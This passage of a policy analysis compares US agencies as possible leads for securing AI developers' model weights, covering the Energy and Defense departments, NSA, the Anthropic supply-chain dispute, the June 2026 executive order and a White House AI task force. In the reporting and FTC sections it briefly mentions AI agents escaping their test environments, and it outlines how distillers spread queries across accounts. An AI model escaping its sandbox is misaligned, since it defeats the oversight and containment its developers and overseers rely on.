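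The department's physical security and vetting have failed at times too. Congress created NNSA around the turn of the century partly because of a scandal over suspected Chinese spying at Los Alamos. In 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. Y-12 had guards, cameras and sensors, but some of the equipment was broken and the guards had grown used to false alarms. An inspector who remembers Y-12 might check whether an AI developer's security equipment works, as well as whether it is installed.

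### Landlord and scientific partner

The department also has its own interests in the AI industry. In 2025, it chose four of its sites for private AI data centers and the power plants to supply them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. As a landlord, it could write security requirements into the leases. A large federal site with guards and its own power supply would suit a developer that wanted to build a highly secure data center.

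*Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), a public comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, recommends several lease conditions. The department would require a list of all the components in a data center's software, which would make hidden weaknesses easier to find, along with protected on-site power supplies and plans for operating during a cyberattack or a storm. These conditions would mostly keep a data center running. A lease meant to prevent theft would also need to cover, for example, hardware limits on outgoing data and the vetting of staff.

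Leases would give the department influence only over companies that want its land, and it might not use that influence. Officials who have promised the White House new data centers will not want to drive tenants away with expensive requirements or report that a building on their own site is insecure. The Genesis Mission adds to the problem because, if a developer is giving the department free access to its models, the officials who benefit may object when their colleagues propose to inspect that developer.

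The department's links with AI developers are also with the wrong people for this job. On December 18, 2025, it signed an agreement with OpenAI to explore more work together on AI and advanced computing. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) presents the purpose as speeding up science. The employees who work on such projects are mostly researchers and may never meet the people who guard the company's model weights. The department has spent years building relationships with security teams at utilities, but it would have to start almost from scratch with those at AI companies.

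### How the Energy Department does on the six tests

| Test | The department's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Emergency powers over the grid, but none over AI developers; can set conditions for tenants on its land | Weak |
| Money and staff | Large laboratories that can pay above the federal scale, but no budget for protecting AI developers | Moderate to strong |
| Knowledge of frontier AI | Runs huge computers and tests models for nuclear risks; less experience than CAISI of testing general abilities | Moderate to strong |
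| Knowledge of espionage and protective security | Decades of guarding nuclear secrets, with its own clearances and counterintelligence staff; some serious failures | Strong |
| Trust and access | OpenAI has placed a model at Los Alamos; few known ties with developers' security teams | Moderate |
| Freedom from conflicting duties | Hosts data centers and depends on AI companies as scientific partners | Weak to moderate |

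The department has more expertise than CISA or Commerce, and its conflicts of interest are probably milder than Commerce's because its main mission is not to promote the AI industry. It could reduce those conflicts further by putting the inspectors in NNSA, away from the offices that run the Genesis Mission and lease out land.

The larger doubt is whether the laboratories would give the work enough attention. Their best security specialists already protect nuclear weapons, and the White House has told the laboratories to use AI for scientific research. Without a budget and staff reserved for AI developers, the department could easily be unable to spare the right experts for an inspection.

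## The Defense Department and the NSA as the lead agency

The Defense Department is the lead agency for the defense industrial base, the sector made up of its suppliers, and can refuse to buy from a company with poor security. It also contains the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and probably knows more than any civilian agency about how other states break into networks. But the department is a large customer of AI developers, and it spent most of 2026 in court against one of them.

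### Free services for contractors

NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center gives free cybersecurity services to any company that has a defense contract or access to non-public defense information. One service simulates attacks to find weaknesses inside a contractor's network. Another gives contractors threat intelligence that isn't public. A leaflet from NSA (2024) matches the services to security rules that contractors already have to meet, which gives small firms a practical reason to enroll.

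The center had signed up more than 1,000 partners by May 2024, according to NSA (2024). That is a small part of the sector, since the department expects its new certification rules to affect more than 200,000 companies. The department's Cyber Crime Center runs a separate program for sharing threat information with contractors, and ExecutiveGov's *War Department’s DIB Cybersecurity Program Seeking New Industry Partners* reports that the program was looking for new members.

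As with CISA's help, a frontier developer would gain more from the intelligence than from the network tests.

### CMMC and the record on compliance

Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive defense information have had to follow 110 security requirements from NIST. For years, they mostly attested to their own compliance. The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to check whether they comply.

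| CMMC level | What it protects | Requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified defense information | 110 | The company or an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The same kind of information in the most sensitive programs | The same 110, plus 24 aimed at advanced attackers | The Defense Department, every three years |

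The department began putting CMMC into new contracts on November 10, 2025, mainly as self-assessments. It scheduled outside certification at level 2 for November 2026, level 3 for November 2027, and the full program for November 2028.

The department needed such a program because its earlier rules had produced a lot of paperwork but little verification. Nearly all its contracts contained the security clause, but in a December 2023 summary of five audits, the department's inspector general reported that contracting officials had repeatedly failed to check whether companies complied. Auditors found contractors that held military information but lacked multifactor logins or strong passwords, which are failures at the level of RAND's SL1.

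GAO found in December 2021 that the Defense Department had not worked out how to measure whether its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program was effective. In January 2025 the department's inspector general criticized weak quality control in the process for authorizing CMMC's outside assessors. The best result on record is still the 42 percent average improvement among companies that volunteered for repeated reviews.

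The department has been much better at writing rules into contracts than at finding out what happens afterwards.

### How far a contract reaches

The Defense Department can put security requirements in its new contracts, a power that the other candidates mostly lack. A company that objects can decline the work. EPA had to rely on a broad reading of an old regulation to impose security requirements on water utilities, and a court blocked it within months.

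CMMC covers the government's information, so it does not require AI developers to protect their model weights, which are their own property. A company could earn a level 3 certificate for the network it uses for defense work while keeping its newest model on a separate, poorly secured one. CMMC also exempts purchases of off-the-shelf commercial products.

The department could close the gap by writing a new clause for AI suppliers, such as one requiring hardware limits on outgoing data wherever a supplier stores the weights of a model it sells to the military. No similar clause appears to exist yet. It would also have to cover models still in training, since a thief would want those most.

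A developer with no defense business could ignore all of this, and one with some could decide that the business isn't worth the trouble. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Even the full amount, $100 million a year, would be a minor loss for a company that earns billions.

The department has more influence over a developer when it can affect the developer's other customers. If it barred its contractors from using a model with poorly protected weights, the developer might lose far more business than its contract with the department. But the department's dispute with Anthropic is partly about how far it can go in imposing such restrictions.

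### The AI Security Center

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in September 2023, inside the Collaboration Center. In April 2024, the new center published its first guide, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* advises organizations to keep model weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network, switch off hardware connections they don't need, and guard against stray signals. A second guide, published in May 2025, covers protecting the data used to train AI systems.

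The advice in NSA's 2024 guide is closer to the problem AI developers face than most federal advice, and RAND and the SL5 Task Force recommend similar measures at their higher security levels. But the guide is short, and NSA wrote it mainly for organizations that run models others built. It covers little of the hard parts of a frontier developer's work, such as securing thousands of chips that exchange pieces of an unfinished model.

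Most of the center's expertise is probably in work that NSA doesn't publish. NSA breaks into foreign networks, designs encryption for the government's most sensitive systems, and watches other states' hackers. Bailey Bickley, who runs its work with defense companies, told ClearanceJobs that NSA has "unique insights" into foreign states' cyber threats, including their plans, intentions and capabilities.

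The NSA's sister agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, handles personnel and physical security. It carries out most federal background investigations and inspects the sites of companies that hold classified contracts. It already knows at least one AI developer well, having vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

Together, the Defense Department and the NSA could fill nearly every role in the earlier example of judging how a developer stores its model weights. The one role they might not be able to fill is the AI infrastructure engineer. The NSA runs large computers, but there is no public evidence that it has trained anything like a frontier model.

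### What the agencies told developers about distillation

On September 8, 2026, NSA, CISA and the FBI jointly warned about Chinese companies' use of distillation, in which a company sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own, weaker model on the answers. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since 2024.

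The agencies acknowledged that distillation is also a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They objected to the scale, concealment and purpose of the China-based campaigns. CyberScoop reports that they consider distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

According to MeriTalk, the companies avoided notice by spreading their requests over different developers, cloud platforms and resellers of access. Suppose, for example, that a company wants a billion tokens of answers. One account asking for that much would stand out, but 5,000 accounts would need only 200,000 tokens each, which a busy programmer could easily use in a few months. If the accounts are divided equally among four developers, each developer can see only a quarter of the campaign and has little reason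 to connect the accounts.

The agencies recommended three steps:

- Get better at spotting unusual prompts, accounts and patterns of use.
- Subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
- Share more intelligence among developers, cloud platforms and resellers.

The third seems the most valuable, because no developer can do it alone. The second could backfire if the developer wrongly suspects an honest customer, who would then get worse answers without knowing it.

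OpenAI and Anthropic could see large distillation campaigns in their own records, without help from intelligence agencies. They had already accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of such campaigns earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House made a similar public accusation in April. The advisory added official confirmation, a combined picture of several platforms, and the judgment that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. A developer could hardly have made that judgment from its own logs.

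The warning became public about two years after the activity began. The agencies may have briefed developers privately long before that, so the date is weak evidence that they were slow.

Distillation is also easier to detect than weight theft, because it is done by querying the model and the developer has a record of every query. An intelligence service that steals weights will try to leave no record, so foreign intelligence could help most there. If NSA learned from a foreign network that a hacking group had broken into a particular developer, it could tell the company to start looking. NSA regularly shares what it knows about particular attackers. On August 26, for example, NSA (2026) joined the FBI and a military cyber unit in a public warning about QTFY, a Chinese-linked group that targets military and critical infrastructure networks.

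### Secrecy and software flaws

NSA's best information comes from sources it would lose if it revealed them. A developer with a facility clearance can at least receive a classified warning, though its engineers without clearances still can't read it.

The NSA has a reason to keep some software flaws secret, because it uses them to spy. For more than five years it knew of a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it for its own use. It told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the NSA's hacking tools. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organizations hadn't installed it two months later, when the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw to disrupt hospitals and companies around the world.

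NSA has sometimes disclosed flaws that it could have exploited, as it did when it publicly reported a major Windows flaw in January 2020. The government weighs such decisions through a formal process that includes civilian departments. But if NSA were the lead agency for AI developers, it would face this choice constantly, because developers use much of the same hardware and software as the foreign organizations NSA spies on.

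### A military agency in civilian companies

American law limits what the armed forces and foreign intelligence agencies can do inside the country. The military generally can't enforce civilian law, and the NSA needs legal authority, usually from a court, to target the communications of people in the United States. Bickley told ClearanceJobs that the NSA "rightly" can't see how foreign hackers are attacking American companies' networks.

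These rules don't stop NSA from helping a company that asks. A developer can agree to share its logs or let a team test its systems by attacking them. The rules matter more when a company refuses help, or when the threat is a person inside it. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of two Chinese companies. The FBI would handle an investigation like that, whichever agency leads on the developer's security.

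Foreign staff and customers are a harder problem. Some of a developer's foreign researchers would object to NSA officers examining their access records and travel, and customers abroad may object even more. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed that the agency obtained foreigners' data from American internet companies, and those companies spent years trying to win back trust. A European bank might reasonably ask whether the agency that inspects a developer's servers can also read the bank's prompts. The developer could lose the contract even if it truthfully answered that the inspectors see only the systems that guard the weights.

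CISA and Commerce have much less of this problem. A civilian lead agency could have its own staff meet with developers and pass on the NSA's warnings, which would give developers most of the benefit of the NSA's help with less of the suspicion.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department buys AI models, so it has to bargain with their developers. Other developers will have noticed how it bargained with Anthropic in 2026.

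Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In fall 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

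The department argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in either use and pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department on practical grounds, arguing that a military that depends on a model faces uncertainty if its developer reserves control over lawful uses.

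Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. It said it had never objected to any particular military operation, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about what the military would do than about who gets to decide.

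A senior official then said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) that the department would make Anthropic "pay a price." On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the military, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

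Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing business with the company.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had exceeded its authority by barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its main remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

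On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from carrying out tasks the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' defense work.

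Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favored the executive.

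The department has largely stopped relying on Anthropic. In September it planned to take all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on October 5 that the department had stopped using Claude, later than planned because so many systems contained it, according to a Korean news story (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The department has expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

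The NSA seems to have taken a different view from its parent department, at least for a while. Two sources told Axios that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April despite the designation (*Scoop*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify this (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). But the California court noted in August that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive settings.

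### What a developer would learn from the dispute

Whichever court was right, the Anthropic case gives developers a reason to be more careful about what they show the Pentagon. Suppose NSA inspectors find a serious flaw in a company's weight storage in January, and the company and the department disagree about a contract in February. The inspectors and the negotiators both answer to the Secretary of Defense, who could cite the flaw as a reason to call the company a risk. A lawyer who knew about the case would probably advise the company to show the inspectors as little as possible.

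The department could promise to keep inspection results away from its buyers. A written rule would help, but the same secretary could change it.

There is some evidence of wider unease in the industry. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief, in their personal capacities, supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. Former secretaries of the military services also filed a brief supporting the company.

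The dispute also tested how much influence contracts give the department over developers. Anthropic gave up the department's business rather than change two terms. Developers might accept security requirements more readily, because they have their own reasons to keep their weights safe. But a company that has lost its defense contracts may also lose its claim to NSA's free services, which are limited to companies that have such contracts or hold defense information. A dispute over how the military may use a model could then leave the model less protected from foreign spies.

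The department's hurry to use AI could also distort its advice in the other direction. In a January 2026 memorandum that ARI quotes, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memorandum was about how the military adopts AI, not how companies store model weights, but an inspector who wanted to delay a delivery by three months would have to argue against it.

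### How the Defense Department does on the six tests

| Test | The department's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Can set terms for suppliers, but has no general power over a developer without defense work | Moderate |
| Money and staff | By far the largest budget of the four candidates; no known team for protecting developers' weights | Moderate to strong |
| Knowledge of frontier AI | An AI Security Center; little public evidence of experience with frontier training | Moderate |
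| Knowledge of espionage and protective security | NSA's knowledge of state hackers, plus staff who vet people and inspect sites | Strong |
| Trust and access | Has cleared at least one developer for secret work, then fought it in court | Weak to moderate |
| Freedom from conflicting duties | Buys models, bargains over their use and exploits software flaws | Weak |

The NSA's director also decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the June 2026 executive order, and this work should give the agency more experience with the models themselves.

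The Defense Department and the Energy Department are the strongest candidates on expertise, and the Defense Department, through NSA, knows more about how foreign hackers work. Its main weakness is that it would be inspecting companies while it keeps buying their AI models and bargaining over how it may use them. More money can't fix this, and the better the models get, the more the department will want from those companies. NSA could still supply warnings and attack teams to a civilian lead agency, but developers would need to believe that the department won't use what they show those teams in the next contract negotiation.

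## How the White House divided the work in 2026

The White House has not chosen a lead agency for AI developers' security. In June 2026 President Trump divided the government's work on advanced AI and cybersecurity, giving the main jobs to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. In October he added a task force under the director of national intelligence. None of these bodies is known to have the job of checking whether a developer could protect its model weights from a foreign spy.

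### The June order, clause by clause

The White House order of June 2, EO 14409, is mostly about testing new AI models before release and fixing weaknesses in software and networks.

| Clause | Task | In charge | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) and (b) | Defend national security and military systems | Committee on National Security Systems; Defense Department | 30 days |
| 2(c) | Defend civilian agencies' systems; help hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools | CISA | 30 days |
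| 2(d) | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 30 days |
| 2(e) | Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | Office of Management and Budget | 30 days |
| 2(f) | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 60 days |
| 3(a) | Design classified tests of models' hacking ability and set a threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA director decides which models pass it | 60 days |
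| 3(b) | Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 60 days |
| 4 | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney general | None |

The NSA director decides whether a model passes the threshold to be a "covered frontier model," after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. Because the tests are classified, the public can't see how the government decides. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria.

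A developer that is finishing a model and suspects it is above the threshold can ask the government to check, though neither this step nor any later one is mandatory. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, such as a power company that would use the model to find flaws in its own systems.

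The three agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. This is a small role for the department that contains CAISI and has testing agreements with most of the leading developers. The focus on hacking and the need for secrecy probably explain why the role is so limited.

Under clause 3(c), this part of the order can't be read to authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Congress can still create a licensing system, and agencies can still use powers they have under other laws. But the three agencies can't make the voluntary framework mandatory. The order also provides no new money.

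### What it does for developers' own security

One of the order's stated aims is to protect American "intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries." Model weights fit that description, but none of the tasks that follow requires a developer to protect its weights or an agency to check whether the developer does.

The only security requirements for frontier models apply when the government gets access to them. That access must come with "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, for cybersecurity and against insider threats. This is an improvement on the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which had no such rules.

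Developers should benefit indirectly from some other clauses. They use much of the same software as everyone else, so each flaw that the clearinghouse helps to fix removes a way into their networks. Prosecutors could charge a thief who used AI to break in, although a foreign intelligence officer is unlikely to appear in an American court. Cooley points out that the order creates no new civil liability. A developer whose poor security let a spy copy a covered model would therefore face no penalty under it.

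The biggest omission is that designating a model does not change how its developer must store it. The NSA director will have identified the models most useful to a hacker, which are also the most dangerous to lose. Equally capable models from a company that has reached RAND's SL3 and one that is barely at SL2 get the same designation and treatment.

The timing is also awkward because a thief can copy weights during training, well before the 30-day period of government access begins. Developers can approach the government about models still under development, but an agency could raise security earlier only if they did so.

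### Gold Eagle

In July, the White House announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, a group for sharing information about software flaws. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the launch to July 14, which was 12 days after the order's deadline. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it with companies and open-source software groups that take part voluntarily.

AI models now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. Gold Eagle's job is to collect reports of flaws, check that they are real, avoid repeated scanning of the same software, and decide which fixes come first. According to the White House, it had already begun this work when it launched, using only existing government powers and resources.

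Suppose five companies scan the same free software library and each finds the same 40 flaws. Without coordination, the volunteers who maintain the library get 200 reports. Gold Eagle could merge these into one list of 40, with the most dangerous first. But if the volunteers can fix only ten flaws a month, they will still need four months to fix them all. As one critic says in ClearanceJobs' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cyber Initiative to Counter Emerging Threats* (2026), "coordination does not create the engineers" needed to install the fixes.

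CISA would have been the obvious agency to run this, since it already scans networks for weaknesses and tracks the flaws that attackers use. The order gives no reason for choosing the Treasury, but several are plausible. Banks are lucrative targets and have the money to act on a warning. The Treasury is their lead agency, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent emphasized financial institutions at the launch. The Treasury had also become more prominent in AI policy, while CISA had lost about a third of its staff.

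Gold Eagle isn't mainly for banks. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that the announcement is not specific to finance, though it advises banks to pay attention. The Treasury therefore has to help set priorities for hospitals and water utilities, whose systems it has had little reason to study.

### Could the Treasury lead on AI developers?

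The Treasury's new role makes it a fifth candidate for lead agency, with some useful legal powers. It chairs the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies, which can require security measures before it approves a deal. A developer that wanted money from a foreign government's investment fund might have to accept inspections. The Treasury can also impose sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that benefit from their thefts. Neither power would help much with a developer that has only American investors and has not yet had anything stolen.

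The Treasury's record and expertise are weaker. In GAO's audits of the cybersecurity framework, it did worse than any other lead agency at finding out what its sector was doing. It has intelligence analysts, but they mostly trace money, and there is no public evidence that it employs people who understand how developers train or store frontier models. Its conflicts of interest are probably milder than the Defense Department's, although a Treasury secretary who wants a growing economy and a strong stock market might not welcome a report that a famous AI company is insecure.

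The Treasury could coordinate work that other agencies do, as it does with Gold Eagle, but it would have to borrow almost the whole team for an inspection.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and the public. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) instead reports that Clayton and Ferguson lead it together.

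Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Bessent are also members. Riley lists two outside advisers, former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March.

The force has no statutory authority and no budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its charter requires it to plan for threats from AI while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture." It can recommend only actions that agencies could take under their existing powers, so it is unlikely to propose a new law that would let an agency require better security.

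The task force's main product will be a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which will also cover how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day deadline. The report is therefore due around February 12, 2027. The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Protecting model weights could fit under cybersecurity or the control of models, but it isn't a separate topic.

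Having an intelligence director in charge could help developers, because Clayton can ask the intelligence agencies to look for plots against AI companies and press them to quickly share what they find. But Clayton also has to run those agencies, and *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the AI job as covering broad domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton has also said that "the risk of not being first is high" and rejected a coordinated slowdown, so an inspector who wanted to delay a release might get little support.

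### Reporting incidents and the industry accord

So far the force has concentrated on reporting. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At a meeting on November 12, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. Members also discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal trouble. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) links this to cases of AI agents escaping their test environments, some of which developers disclosed only after outside researchers had found them.

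A good reporting standard would also help after a theft, since other developers could check for the same intruder. But the standard depends partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which the force can't renew. The act gives companies legal protection when they monitor their networks and exchange information about threats. Constantin reported that it would expire in December. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI had advised developers to share more information about Chinese distillation campaigns. If the law lapses, a cautious company lawyer has a reason to advise against sharing it.

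The force also has to carry out an accord that the president reached with AI companies shortly before he announced the force. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed the one-page document, which has no penalties or timeline. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. This matters for security because both run data centers that serve other developers' models.

According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Clayton knows this approach from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises an industry body that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Federal law requires brokers to join that body. Without such a law, an AI body would be much weaker, because a developer that disliked an inspector's findings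 could leave.

### The missing agency

CISA has no announced place on the task force, although the June order made it one of three agencies in charge of the model tests. In early October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described CISA as "nowhere to be seen." A month later, Geller reported experts' warnings that the task force could struggle in its work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

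The warning seems right about infrastructure. Of the officials named so far, only Bessent and Hegseth run departments that lead a sector, so none represents the agencies responsible for water, healthcare or the electric grid. CISA has contacts in all three sectors. Its absence matters less for protecting model weights, where it has little expertise, but it is probably the lead agency for AI developers by law.

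It is unclear why the White House left CISA out. The closest thing to an official explanation may be the White House's November 26 statement, *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It presents the administration's work as a coordinated effort across the government, beginning with the modernization of federal systems. That fairly describes much of the June order, but it doesn't address the experts' objection, which was about who deals with private companies.

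### An investigator at the table

The FTC under Ferguson is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit AI model evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Stan reported in early October that formal demands would probably follow within weeks, and noted that Ferguson had been present when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord.

This could easily make developers less candid. The FTC has often sued companies for failing to protect data as they had promised. If Anthropic told the force that an intruder had nearly copied one of its models, Ferguson would know about a weakness that might contradict the company's public claims about its security. The 2015 law restricts regulators' use of threat information that companies share under it, which is another reason its expiry would matter. Anthropic would also be talking to Hegseth, whose department was still treating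 the company as a supply chain risk.

The FTC, however, has a power that the other candidates mostly lack. It could sue a developer for deception if the developer advertised strong protection for its weights and didn't have it. FTC settlements often require a company to run a security program and submit to outside assessments for 20 years. This kind of enforcement improves security slowly and works best against companies that make specific promises, so it might also lead developers to promise less. The White House could reduce the damage to trust by keeping security reports away from Ferguson's investigators, but companies would find it hard to check a private promise to do so.

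### One lead or several

The case for sharing the work is that every candidate for the lead has a serious weakness. The NSA can judge a model's hacking ability without the Defense Department inspecting the company that made it. The Treasury can sort software flaws while CISA rebuilds. If one agency loses its staff or falls out with a developer, the others can continue the work.

Suppose a developer notices that a very large encrypted file has left its network. The FBI would investigate, CISA could help shut the intruder out, the NSA might recognize the method, and CAISI could estimate what a stolen model could do. If the intruder had used an unknown software flaw, the Treasury would want it for Gold Eagle. But the June order doesn't give any of these agencies the job of establishing whether the file contained model weights, or of checking three months later whether the developer has closed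 the security gap.

Sharing the work also requires more working relationships. Ten developers dealing separately with those five bodies would need 50, but if one of the five were the lead, they would need only ten, plus four between the lead and the others. Developers would still want direct contact with the FBI in an emergency, because a single contact can become a bottleneck, but they wouldn't have to explain their network to five groups of officials.

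Matt Hayden, the former DHS official, predicted a turf war to CyberScoop. It would resemble the failed attempt to make space a critical infrastructure sector, which too many agencies could have led. The Federal Communications Commission licenses satellite communications, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches, the Commerce Department licenses private imaging satellites, and the military runs GPS.

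Agencies still worked on the security of space systems. When hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems at the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CISA and the FBI warned satellite companies and their customers within weeks. The government can evidently send out a warning without a designated lead. But no single agency was responsible for the harder job of checking companies' defences before an attack.

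Choosing a lead for frontier developers should be easier than creating a space sector. There are only a handful of companies, and they probably have a lead agency already. The president doesn't need every department's consent to assign a task, as the June order showed. But Hayden's warning would still apply after the choice was made. The lead would depend on specialists and intelligence from other agencies, and an agency that had opposed the choice could be slow to provide either.

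### A new office, or the White House itself

Some proposals put less weight on who is in charge. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, argue that any of an AI czar, a new force or the existing agencies could do the work if given clear goals, authority and accountability. Both work at Auburn University's McCrary Institute, which studies threats to infrastructure. They want independent evaluators inside each frontier developer, with access similar to an employee's, and officials who can order a company to pause when its safeguards fall too far behind its models.

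Cilluffo and Sellers are right that giving an agency a title achieves little by itself, but the choice of agency affects whether their plan would work. An evaluator with an employee's access would see the weaknesses that a developer might hesitate to show the Pentagon or the FTC, and somebody must have the power to order a pause. They would have NIST write the common criteria with the sector agencies, but they don't name the "designated authorities".

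Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, also want more from the existing agencies. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that their October letter called for new safety standards and more rigorous tests, including tests of whether models can escape their sandboxes. Those tests would show more about the models than about how well a company guards them.

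White House leadership has a clear advantage over these arrangements because it can settle disputes between departments, but it can also change quickly. Clayton is the administration's second AI czar in less than two years, and the next president could abolish the force on the first day. The Office of the National Cyber Director would be more permanent because Congress created it by law and the Senate confirms its head. The June order has agencies consult the director on most of the important tasks but doesn't put the director in charge of any of them. The office is small and advises on policy, so it could decide which agency inspects a developer but couldn't do the inspection itself.

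A new agency could avoid the conflicts of interest that weaken Commerce, Energy and Defense. But it would start with no staff, no secure offices and no relationships with developers, and Congress would have to pass a law to give it any real power. If it took two years to open, its first inspectors would arrive after developers had made most of the important decisions about buildings and chips.
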